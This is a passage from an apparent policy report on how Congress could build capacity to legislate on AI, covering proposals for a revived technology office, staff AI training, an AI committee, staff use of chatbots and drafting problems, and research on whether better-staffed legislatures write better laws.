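Supporters have nevertheless kept introducing bills, mainly because they want a different kind of office. The latest, H.R. 10946, came on October 29, 2026, from four Democrats, led by Mark Takano of California, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI. One of the Democrats, Sean Casten of Illinois, gave a good reason for it in Rep. Don Beyer's release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Even a member with a technical background is a layperson on most technical bills. Casten, for example, feels able to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

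The bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could staff it for up to a year each. The office would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. The bill does not name a budget, and the $6 million is the supporters' most recent request.

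According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a 2019 version would also have let any member request an assessment and required the office to publish its final reports. Opening the office to all 535 voting members would give more of them a reason to defend it than the old OTA did.

Answering members' questions would also fill the office's time quickly. At about $167,000 a person, the rate in the proposal for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, $6 million would pay for 36 people. If 25 of them answered questions and each member asked two a year, each analyst would have 43 to answer, nearly one a week, and no one would have much time for a study like OTA's. The office would be more like a small CRS with better engineers than like OTA, which closed in 1995.

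Two weeks is fast enough to help an aide draft a bill but too slow for a markup, where the text may appear only 24 hours ahead. The one-year limit would keep the staff's knowledge current in a fast-changing field, but it would also reopen the dispute about fellows. An engineer on leave from an AI company could write the office's answer on how Congress should test that company's models, so the office would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

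None of the bills has passed. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican backing the 2019 version, which died in the House Administration Committee. The 2022 and 2023 versions died there too, and LegiScan shows 11 Democrats and no Republicans backing the 2023 one. H.R. 10946 will lapse in early January unless it passes in the last weeks of the session. If it lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control.

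A revived OTA would mostly address the shortage of knowledge. It would save aides some research time but would not give them more hours to use the answers. Members' lack of demand for technical advice may be less of a problem than it was in 1995, at least for AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which gives members a reason to seek advice. But the evidence that a new office would improve laws consists of OTA's history and a few correlations, and no one has compared bills written with its help to bills written without it.

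### An office to teach Congress to use AI

In March 2026, POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, proposed a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH) to House appropriators. The office would help aides use AI rather than advise them on how to regulate it. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, asked for $1 million to set it up as an independent, nonpartisan House office. Its first six staff would run training and office hours and write practical guides for members' offices and committees. The proposal is modeled on the House's whistleblower office, which Congress created to fill a gap left by existing offices.

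House aides received Microsoft's Copilot assistant in stages, and Microsoft has run the official training since February 2026. The House also has an AI Center of Excellence, but it has had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson reported that aides at every training session felt behind and were unsure what the rules allowed. New tools can wait more than a year for the House's security review, and some applicants never get a formal answer. Wilson asked for another $500,000 to speed up these reviews and $650,000 to let eight support offices, including CBO and the House's drafting lawyers, try AI tools.

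C-TECH would reduce the shortage of time if the tools save staff hours. It might also slightly reduce the shortage of knowledge, because members and aides who use AI regularly are less likely to underrate it. But using a chatbot to summarize bills doesn't teach an aide whether outside testers can reliably detect a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

The evidence for C-TECH comes mostly from Wilson's own training sessions, and aides who sign up for AI training are probably more likely than others to feel they need it. C-TECH's six staff would also have to cover 435 members' offices, about 72 each, in addition to any committees they helped. Each House member chooses the technology for their own office, which the House modernization committee's *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology* identifies as an obstacle to wider reform. C-TECH could therefore teach and persuade, but it could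 not require anyone to change how they work. Still, it would cost about half as much as running one average House member's office, which is cheap enough for the House to try it for two years and measure the results.

### A committee for AI

Three Democratic senators want a new committee on AI, either instead of new advisers or as well as them. Keith (2026) reported in September, in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and asked them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. He said it would complement existing committees and keep constant attention on AI. Four days later Van Hollen proposed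 a joint committee of both chambers and a restored OTA (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

The Senate can create a select committee on its own and decide whether that committee can send bills to the floor. A joint committee needs the House's agreement, and most joint committees can study a subject and hold hearings but cannot report bills. None of the three proposals, as described, specifies whether the new body could mark up legislation, which matters more than its name. Without that power, it would have to pass its ideas to other committees, as the House's select committee on China does.

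Van Hollen's argument for a new committee is that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. The main divisions are these:

| Part of an AI law | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and consumer protection | Commerce | Energy and Commerce; Science |
| Liability, copyright and antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Export controls on chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
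| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Workers and schools | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Education and Workforce |
| The government's own use of AI | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight |

The Senate normally refers a bill to the committee that covers its main subject, while the House can refer it to several. If the Model Testing Act reached the Senate with only its testing rule, it would probably go to the Commerce Committee. If the sponsor added a section that made developers liable for damage, the Judiciary Committee would want a say. A tax credit for testing companies would involve the Finance Committee. Each of these committees has a few aides who know part of the subject, and no committee has the job of checking that the parts fit together.

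Senators who would lose some of this authority have objected, including Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs Commerce until January, and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on Finance. They have an obvious interest in protecting their jurisdiction, but they also have a practical point. Commerce already has staff who have worked on AI testing bills, and a new committee would have to hire and train its own or take them from committees that need them. If it shared jurisdiction with the older committees, a bill's sponsor would have one more chair to satisfy.

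In 1946 Congress gave a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy nearly complete control of nuclear legislation, including the power to report bills in both chambers. Its members and staff became experts and moved bills efficiently. Critics complained for years that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee whose members spend all their hearings with the same few companies could come to promote those companies.

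Congress had trouble consolidating its oversight of homeland security. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission noted that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent the next year, but older committees kept much of their authority, and the department still answered to dozens of panels. A Senate AI committee would probably meet resistance too, because the chairs who would have to give up authority are among the most powerful senators.

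An AI committee would address the shortages of people and knowledge. With the average House committee's budget of about $9 million a year, it could employ several dozen aides who work only on AI. But it would leave members with even less time, because every senator on it would have another set of hearings to attend. It also would not add Senate floor time. Van Hollen complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with AI, but a new committee would speed up only the work done before a bill reaches the floor.

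Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in 2023 to Schumer's closed AI forums and now want the Senate to do its AI work in public. A committee would also be more open than the forums, because its hearings would normally be public and leave a transcript that aides could use later.

Van Hollen, the most prominent sponsor of the idea of an AI committee, lost his best chance to create one on December 1, 2026, when Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader instead (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen got 12 votes (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). The result is weak evidence of how many senators want an AI committee, since they were choosing a leader and Hickenlooper had put the idea to both candidates. Before the vote, Schumer's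 office said he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, which suggests that the existing committees will write the first bills.

Members of Congress have started a bipartisan AI caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is an informal group with no budget, staff, or power over bills, so it costs almost nothing and takes no jurisdiction from committee chairs. It can bring together members who already care about AI and tell their colleagues whom to ask about it. The same few aides in members' own offices would still have to do the research its members need.

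## Do AI tools save congressional staff time?

Chatbots could free up time for the aides who already work on AI bills, without Congress adding staff, advisers or committees. Aides in both chambers now use chatbots for official work, and some say it saves time. But no one appears to have measured the savings across Congress, and some of the work is shifted to other offices rather than eliminated. Most complaints about this come from people who work with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft and check bills.

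### What each chamber allows

The House and Senate approve software separately. In March 2026 the office of the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, which runs the chamber's security and computers, approved three chatbots for use with Senate data. Every Senate employee can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat and gets a free license for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the text in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The House allows the same three plus Anthropic's Claude, as Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation explained to Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*

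A September 2024 policy generally lets House aides use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. A manager has to approve its use for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. Current guidance also bars House staff from using AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalize legislation, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Aides in both chambers are supposed to keep constituents' personal information out of the tools.

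The Senate does not let its staff use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate about AI safety, McDaniel (2026) reported in September in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, identifies these tools as agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code that carry out many-step tasks without a prompt for each step. The Senate's Copilot cannot search drives, shared folders or email on its own and can use only what an aide puts into a prompt. Hemingway (2026) told appropriators in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* that the Sergeant at Arms would review agents in fiscal 2027, which began in October. The office's staff were already reviewing more than 40 other AI tools.

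Each member sets the rest of the rules for their own office. Wilson told Tews that some members have banned AI from their offices. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets aides use it to speed up their work but not to produce speeches or other final products, and her office holds unannounced checks. Most aides who spoke to the Post did not know their chamber's rules, and nobody the paper asked could name an aide whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

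### What aides do with the tools

Wilson's early training sessions often turned to inventing bill names that form acronyms. Aides now also ask chatbots to explain complicated policy in plain language, and district offices use them to translate guides to federal programs. Representative Seth Moulton's office uses AI to do research and pull information together, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*. The Post found aides using chatbots to write speeches and news releases, sort mail and prepare questions for hearings. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses.

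The best figures on adoption are for Copilot. According to a December 2025 hearing record (House of Representatives, 2026), 150 member offices had licenses, and every office could get them from January. The House bought 6,000 licenses, and by August roughly half were in use, or about one for every three House employees. These figures exclude aides who use ChatGPT or Claude instead, and they don't measure how often license holders use Copilot or whether it saves them time.

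The Post's only estimate of hours saved comes from Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana. Broome uses Claude for jobs such as listing the television stations in an unfamiliar town, and estimates that it saves three or four hours a week. If a legislative assistant with five policy areas saved three hours a week and spread the time evenly, each area would get about 208 hours a year instead of 177. If all the saved time went to AI policy, the aide's hours on that subject would nearly double.

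An office could also spend the time it saves on publicity, which has already taken money from policy work. A Republican press secretary complained to the Post that offices with looser rules had an advantage, saying that with AI "we could churn out so many op-eds."

For about two months in late 2025, some House offices had Copilot and others did not. The House could easily have compared staff hours or turnaround times in the two groups, but did not. The offices that got Copilot first may have been more interested in technology than the rest, but even a rough comparison would have been better evidence than one aide's guess.

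### A pasted reply

Aides save the most time with AI tools when they don't check the output, but then the next reader has to check it. In June 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary. The summary's first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:" because an aide had pasted in a chatbot's reply without removing them.

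Luna wrote that "most staff use it" and later told her own staff to double-check their work. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* describes some confusion about what Claude had done. One of Luna's posts seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited the bill, but she deleted that post and wrote in another that Claude had only written the summary. House rules would have allowed either use.

The stray words did little harm, but the summary was meant to save other people's time. Luna's amendment was one of hundreds filed to the bill, and few aides can read the text of more than a handful. An aide who reads only the summary would notice a time stamp but would probably miss a plausible mistake about what the amendment does.

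### Fixing drafts at the Office of Legislative Counsel

Lawyers in the House office that drafts legislation have to read the text of AI-written bills. Politico reported in 2026 that they could not keep up with the bills that House aides and outside groups were writing with Claude and ChatGPT. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One said that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch.

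That sentence, now the best-known claim about AI in Congress, comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology. The office's head, Warren Burke, was more cautious when he told appropriators in March 2026 that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He also said the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload," which suggests that most of the increase had yet to arrive.

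The claim is plausible because the lawyers normally settle open questions with the aide before they write. A chatbot's draft of the Model Testing Act would probably already define "new model" and set a penalty. The lawyer would have to ask about both because the draft would not show which details the member chose and which the chatbot filled in, and the aide may not have noticed that these were open questions.

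Even small errors can change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI would miss the differences among a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Another person who works with the office described a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, which could exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal program. Wrong references to existing law are also common, and someone has to look up every reference to find them.

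TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* argues that chatbots are speeding up a decline that was already under way. For much of the postwar period, the House's chief tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned committee staff about each policy choice before anyone wrote statutory text. In the mid-1990s, the tax-writing committee began to require full text before a markup, and more proposals came in from outside groups. But the blog also suggests that aides could recover some of the old method if they used AI to work through the choices with experts before drafting.

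When chatbot drafts add to the lawyers' backlog, they mainly delay other members' bills, because the lawyers serve individual members last. A backlog also leaves the lawyers less time to train aides. Burke told appropriators in 2025 that the workload already left too little time for joint drafting sessions, the main way the lawyers teach aides to understand and explain bills. Aides who learn less from the lawyers will probably write worse drafts, with or without a chatbot.

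Hiring has helped somewhat. The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 78 in the first session of the current Congress, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. Over the first 13 months of this Congress, the office received about 300 requests per attorney, roughly one per working day.

The lawyers are testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research, and they already use the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. The suite grew out of a project that the House Clerk's office described in 2019 as an "artificial intelligence engine." Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reported that lawyers then had to check its output by hand. The current version returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, so users know what to check. A chatbot's draft has no such warnings. Politico found no case in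 which either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI, so the lawyers or other readers may be catching the worst drafts.

### What the 72 percent figure counts

Coverage of the Politico story, including Gizmodo's, often cited a 72 percent increase in requests for legislation from 2023 to 2025. That figure comes from Burke's 2025 testimony and compares only the first 60 days of each Congress. The Next Web found a later count in the March 2026 testimony, and subtracting the earlier count from it gives the number of requests made in between.

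| House requests and bills | Congress that began in 2023 | Congress that began in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, first 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Bills introduced, first 60 days | 1,259 | 1,744 | +39% |
| Requests, first 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |
| Requests, day 61 to month 13 | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the whole increase came in the first two months. After that, the office received slightly fewer requests than in the previous Congress. AI probably explains little of this pattern, because aides' access to chatbots grew during 2025, and an increase caused by AI should have grown too. The House bought its Copilot licenses that summer, after the surge had ended.

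Politics better explains the early rush. Republicans took control of both chambers and the presidency in January 2025, so their bills had a better chance of becoming law than in 2023, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate. The House also spent the first days of 2023 fighting over the Speaker's election.

Most of the longer-term growth in bill introductions also predates chatbots. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress that began in 2015 and 10,564 in the one that began in 2023. About 79 percent of that increase came by the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Testifying in 2025, Burke did not attribute the rise in requests to AI.

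Burke has offered another reason why bills may take longer to write. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Burke told appropriators that the decision may be prompting members to ask for more detailed bills, according to Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025). More detailed bills take more work to draft, regardless of who wrote the first version.

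The complaint about AI drafts could still be right, because officials say each request takes longer, and a count of requests doesn't measure that. To test the complaint, the office would have to record which drafts came from a chatbot and how many hours its lawyers spent on each. Aides might not cooperate, since one told Politico that using AI to write bills still feels taboo.

### The trial at the Congressional Research Service

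In the most systematic test of AI in Congress, fewer than 3 percent of AI-written bill summaries met the standards of the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS has a backlog of bills to summarize, especially bills that never reach the floor. Over two years it tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills and judged the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Its director, Karen Donfried, reported the result to the House Administration Committee in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1 reports 3,000 summaries, which would fit if the models summarized some bills more than once.

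The 3 percent figure is weaker evidence about current tools than it appears. The trial ran for two years, so some of the six models were probably out of date by the end, and neither FedScoop nor the committee's account names them. A single percentage for all six also doesn't show how much better the best model did than the worst. And CRS assessed whether a summary was good enough to use, not whether an analyst could fix it faster than writing a new one. A draft with one wrong date would count as a failure, even though correcting it might easily save the analyst time.

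CRS also needs a higher standard of accuracy than most aides do, because every office relies on its summaries and an error can spread across Congress. An aide deciding which of 100 AI bills to read closely can tolerate some mistakes, as long as the office doesn't vote or write to constituents based on the summary alone.

Donfried has since changed the approach. CRS wants to divide the job into steps and give AI the ones it can do reliably, rather than ask a model for a finished summary. For example, AI could work out which bills are heading to the floor so that analysts can start with those. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried advises aides with constituents' questions to go to CRS first because "I am not confident in the accuracy of AI models."

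Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers and a more specialized model that could handle confidential material. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, separately wants $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government. CRS and the library also plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in fiscal 2027. If they published the results for each product, including the hours analysts spent on corrections, other offices would learn far more than they did from the first trial.

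### Could AI stretch attention?

Supporters of these tools point to the shortage of staff time. The Washington Examiner says chatbots help when huge bills arrive hours before a vote. If a chatbot halved the time that an aide with five policy areas spends skimming AI bills, it would save about 27 hours a year, or 15 percent of the aide's time for AI policy.

The time saved could matter most before a markup. An aide with one working day to read a bill as long as the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan can read fewer than half the pages closely, and a chatbot could help choose which ones. It could also answer narrow questions. The House member who voted for a 2025 budget bill without knowing that it would restrict state AI laws could have found out in minutes if someone in the office had thought to ask about it. No one has tested how often such answers are right for bills before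 Congress, and the CRS trial is a reason to check them against the text.

Small offices have the most to gain from AI tools. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and told the Post that she uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. A House member with one aide for technology, energy and veterans' affairs has a milder version of the same problem. But the offices that most need a chatbot's help are also the least able to check it, because they have nobody who knows the subject. The same is true of free help from lobbyists. It is unknown whether such offices produce better bills with AI or only more of them.

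The tools also help the people who write to Congress. Noveck told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 per member. AI can sort that mail faster but also produce more of it. Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) quotes an advertisement for software that lets lobbyists search the whole defense bill in seconds and email a dozen congressional aides without touching a keyboard. If outsiders speed up as much as congressional offices do, aides may have no more free time than before.

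*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument, that AI could let Congress oversee more of the government without more staff. Caputo argues that agencies need experts to regulate complicated technology, but that the more expert their work becomes, the harder it is for Congress and the courts to understand. In one example, an agency took three years to change a single number in an air pollution standard, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a decision and answer overseers' questions about large records, all at much lower cost.

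Overseers would then check the reasons for a decision instead of confirming that the paperwork exists. An aide could ask an AI tool which comments disputed the agency's estimate of health benefits and how the agency answered them, which might otherwise take weeks. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, so they may produce decisions faster than committees can review them by hand. A person familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress cannot perform effective oversight unless it keeps pace with the executive branch.

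Caputo's article is a proposal, and no committee has measured whether AI lets it examine more agency decisions or catch more mistakes. Caputo accepts that the tools would need testing in each field and legal safeguards. The Senate's rules would also limit them. An AI agent could search thousands of files for a contradiction, but an aide with an approved chatbot has to choose and supply the documents. This restriction protects confidential material, which a program with access to shared folders could expose, but it leaves much of the work to the aide.

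Even if the tools work as well as Caputo hopes, members would still have to act on the findings. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, information accumulates with little effect until leaders pay attention to it, and AI could produce much more of it. A committee that found ten times as many questionable decisions would still have the same members and the same number of hearing days to ask about them.

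## Do better-staffed legislatures write better laws?

Extra staff hours, whether from chatbots or new hires, are worth paying for only if they lead to better legislation, and some evidence suggests that they do. House members get more bills through Congress when they employ a long-serving policy aide, and state legislatures with more resources copy less text from other states. But researchers have mostly studied how far bills get and how original their wording is, because those are easier to observe than whether a law works.

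### What counts as a better law

| Sense of quality | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How far a member's bills get, with more weight for important ones | A harmful law scores as high as a useful one |
| Precision | Length of the law, or the number of specific duties in it | Long laws can be muddled, and vagueness can be deliberate |
| Originality | Overlap with the wording of earlier bills | Copying a good law can be sensible |
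| Few drafting errors | Vetoes, corrections and lawsuits | Only the errors that someone notices count |
| Results | Change in the problem the law addresses | Many other things also affect the problem |

Nobody seems to count drafting errors systematically, so the evidence on them is anecdotal. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) collects several examples. West Virginia legislators who meant to give teachers a smaller raise voted for the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full raise. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control." The sponsor had written the resolution as a prank, and no one had checked the name. These cases show that legislators sometimes vote for texts they haven't read, but they don't show whether better-staffed legislatures do so less often.

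### Experienced aides and the bills that advance

The usual measure of progress is the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman developed for members of Congress. They count how many of a member's bills reach each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House and enactment. They count commemorative, ordinary and major bills separately, then combine the counts into one score that averages 1 in each two-year Congress. One extra point is roughly equivalent to writing one more major bill and getting it enacted.

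The score leaves out amendments and work on other members' bills. If the Model Testing Act became law as an amendment to the defense bill, its sponsor would get credit only for the steps the standalone bill had completed.

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) compared these scores with the experience of legislative aides in House members' personal offices from 1997 to 2013. It measured experience as years worked in Congress, both for all of an office's aides together and for the longest-serving one. The table gives the change in a member's score associated with five more years of experience.

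| House members | Five more years across all legislative aides | Five more years for the most senior one |
|---|---|---|
| All members | +3%, not significant | +17% |
| Committee chairs | +14% | +36% |
| Members who are not chairs | +2%, not significant | +14% |
| First-term members | +11% | no estimate |

Neither the number of legislative aides nor the money an office spent on them made a significant difference. The researchers conclude that Congress would gain more by keeping its longest-serving aides than by raising staff numbers or pay across the board.

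The estimates have wide margins. The 17 percent gain for all members could be as small as 5 percent or as large as 29. A five-year increase is also large, since the most senior legislative aide in an average office had served for less than five years. The finding on staff size comes from offices with the same cap on staff and similar budgets. It suggests that one more legislative aide adds little to the five or six an office already has, but it doesn't show what would happen if Congress doubled every office's budget.

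### Do able members simply hire able aides?

A skilled and ambitious member would probably pass more bills regardless of staff, and experienced aides may prefer to work for such a member. If so, an office could have both veteran aides and a high score without one causing the other.

Crosson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each member with the same member in other years, so fixed traits such as talent can't explain the differences. This doesn't fully answer the objection, though they write that it does, because a member who decides to get serious about legislation may hire a veteran aide and work harder on bills in the same year. They also could not use this method for first-term members, who have no earlier term to compare. Some new members may score higher because people who look for experienced aides also tend to be people who pass bills.

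Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used aides who changed offices to separate what each aide adds from what stays with the member. Their House payroll records for 2016 to 2022 cover about 15,000 aides, of whom roughly 2,800 switched offices. If an aide's new office introduces more bills after the move and the old one introduces fewer, and this pattern repeats across many moves, a statistical model can estimate the aide's contribution. Kao and Ji then compared offices with output above and below the median and estimated how much of the gap came from aides.

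| Stage | Share of the gap that comes from aides |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% |
| Bills that leave committee or pass the House | 20–25% |
| Bills that become law | About 40% |
| Legislative Effectiveness Score | About 40% |

The smaller share in the middle stages makes sense because committee staff and party leaders take over then. Kao and Ji suggest that personal aides matter again at the end because negotiating with the Senate and the White House takes people and contacts.

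This method could mislead if aides tended to join offices that were already becoming more productive. Kao and Ji checked for this and found no sign of it. Output changed when the aide arrived, and the change lasted until the aide left. The researchers also estimated each aide's effect from half of the quarters in their data and used those estimates to predict changes in the other half.

Aides account for 49 percent of the difference between offices, not 49 percent of the work. Kao and Ji counted every bill that a member had signed onto when it was introduced, including bills that other offices wrote. Their estimate for aides also includes the effect of anything that moves with an aide, such as a lobbyist who keeps sending drafts to the same person. But if an aide never changes offices, the model credits the aide's contribution to the member, which understates the importance of staff.

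Kao and Ji found that effective aides achieve more with effective members, so a strong aide may accomplish less than expected in a weak office. They also found that aides produced less legislation after promotion to chief of staff, and that offices with a larger share of managers were less productive. A House office that promotes its best policy aide to management, the usual reward, may therefore lose some of that aide's legislative work.

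A sudden cut in House staff in 1995 offers another test. Until then, certain groups of members, such as the Democratic Study Group, could use House money and offices to employ shared staff, who researched bills for them. The new Republican majority ended this in its first days. According to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, the members who had led these groups became less effective than similar colleagues in their own parties. Because the leaders did not choose to lose their staff, this is better evidence than a comparison of offices that chose different staffs. But Democrats lost their majority at the same time. The leaders of the Democratic Study Group had been better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, and they might have lost some of that advantage in the minority even if they had kept their staff.

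### Precision and copying in the states

Congress is only one legislature, so researchers comparing well-funded and poorly funded legislatures usually study the states. They often rank state legislatures by professionalism, an index that combines staff resources, session length and legislators' pay. California, with full-time legislators and large staffs, ranks at the top, and New Hampshire ranks at the bottom.

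*Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, is the classic study of how precisely legislatures write laws. They compared state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, using a law's length to measure how tightly it bound the agency in charge and legislators' pay to measure capacity. Laws tended to be longer where legislators were better paid and where the legislature and the governor were in conflict. Huber and Shipan argue that legislators write detailed laws when they have both the ability to do so and a reason to distrust the officials who will apply them.

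Length is a crude measure, and later researchers have used software that identifies who must or may do what in each sentence. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli applied this method to state laws and found that legislatures wrote more detailed laws after reforms made agencies more independent. Their result concerns politics, not staffing, but it suggests that a law may be vague for reasons other than a lack of drafting time. Members of Congress who trust the Commerce Department might deliberately leave the details of an AI testing rule to its experts.

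The evidence on copying is more direct. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. Legislators pay $50 a year to belong and get finished bills, research and expert witnesses, while companies pay thousands of dollars. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a young legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

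In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez tested whether legislators with less time and help used model bills more. An internal ALEC document listed 231 model bills that states had enacted in 1995. Hertel-Fernandez compared this list with a 1995 survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time. The statistical model predicts about 14 enactments in the state where legislators gave the least time to policy, relative to campaigning and constituent work, and about two in the state where they gave the most. The median state enacted three. More professional and more liberal legislatures also enacted fewer model bills.

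This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free help for allies. But the study covers 49 states in one year, and its bill count comes from ALEC, which had an interest in claiming successes. Hertel-Fernandez also reports that a lack of capacity mattered most in conservative states, where the least and most professional legislatures differed by 11 bills, compared with three in liberal states. That contrast is weaker than it looks because the model estimates proportional effects, so the same percentage effect produces a larger gap where the starting number is higher. The coefficient testing for an additional effect in conservative states is close to zero.

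Legislators copy from one another as well as from lobbyists. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected nearly 400 state bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They compared the bills by how often each word appeared, with a score of 100 for identical counts. Indiana's 2000 law on parents who give up newborns at a safe place scored 71 against the Texas law of the year before. Whole passages were the same, but Indiana changed the age limit and added protection for the parent's identity.

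More professional legislatures copied less. In the main estimate, a bill in California would score about 21 points lower for copying than a similar bill in New Hampshire. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. When the researchers tested staff spending, session length and pay together, only staff spending had a significant effect, and it was no longer significant in a version of the model with looser assumptions. Staff spending is therefore the most likely explanation, but the study doesn't settle it. The method also ignores word order, so two laws written independently on the same subject will still score as partly similar.

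Legislators who copy bills can also copy their mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from an ALEC model bill. Indiana's legislators combined provisions from other states in a 2015 law on religious freedom, then had to amend it quickly when it became clear that businesses could use it to discriminate against gay customers.

Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell compared the share of copied text in state laws on school bullying, youth vaping and organ donation with student survey data and donor registrations. Copied laws were about 12 percent less successful, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), though Jansa stressed that a copied law was better than none. He suggests that legislators who write their own version have to consult the people affected and notice problems with enforcement. However, states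 with small legislative staffs may also have weaker agencies, and a poorly funded health department could explain part of the difference.

The same objection applies to all of these comparisons. California is richer, larger and more liberal than New Hampshire, and it would probably write different laws even if the two legislatures had equal staffs. Researchers can adjust for wealth and ideology, but with only 50 states they can't adjust for everything.

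### Briefings in a field experiment

Random assignment removes that problem, and Adam Zelizer persuaded a Southern state legislature to allow it. Zelizer worked for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' affairs and briefed randomly chosen members on bills. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that these briefings made legislators about 5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill. The average cosponsorship rate was slightly under 10 percent.

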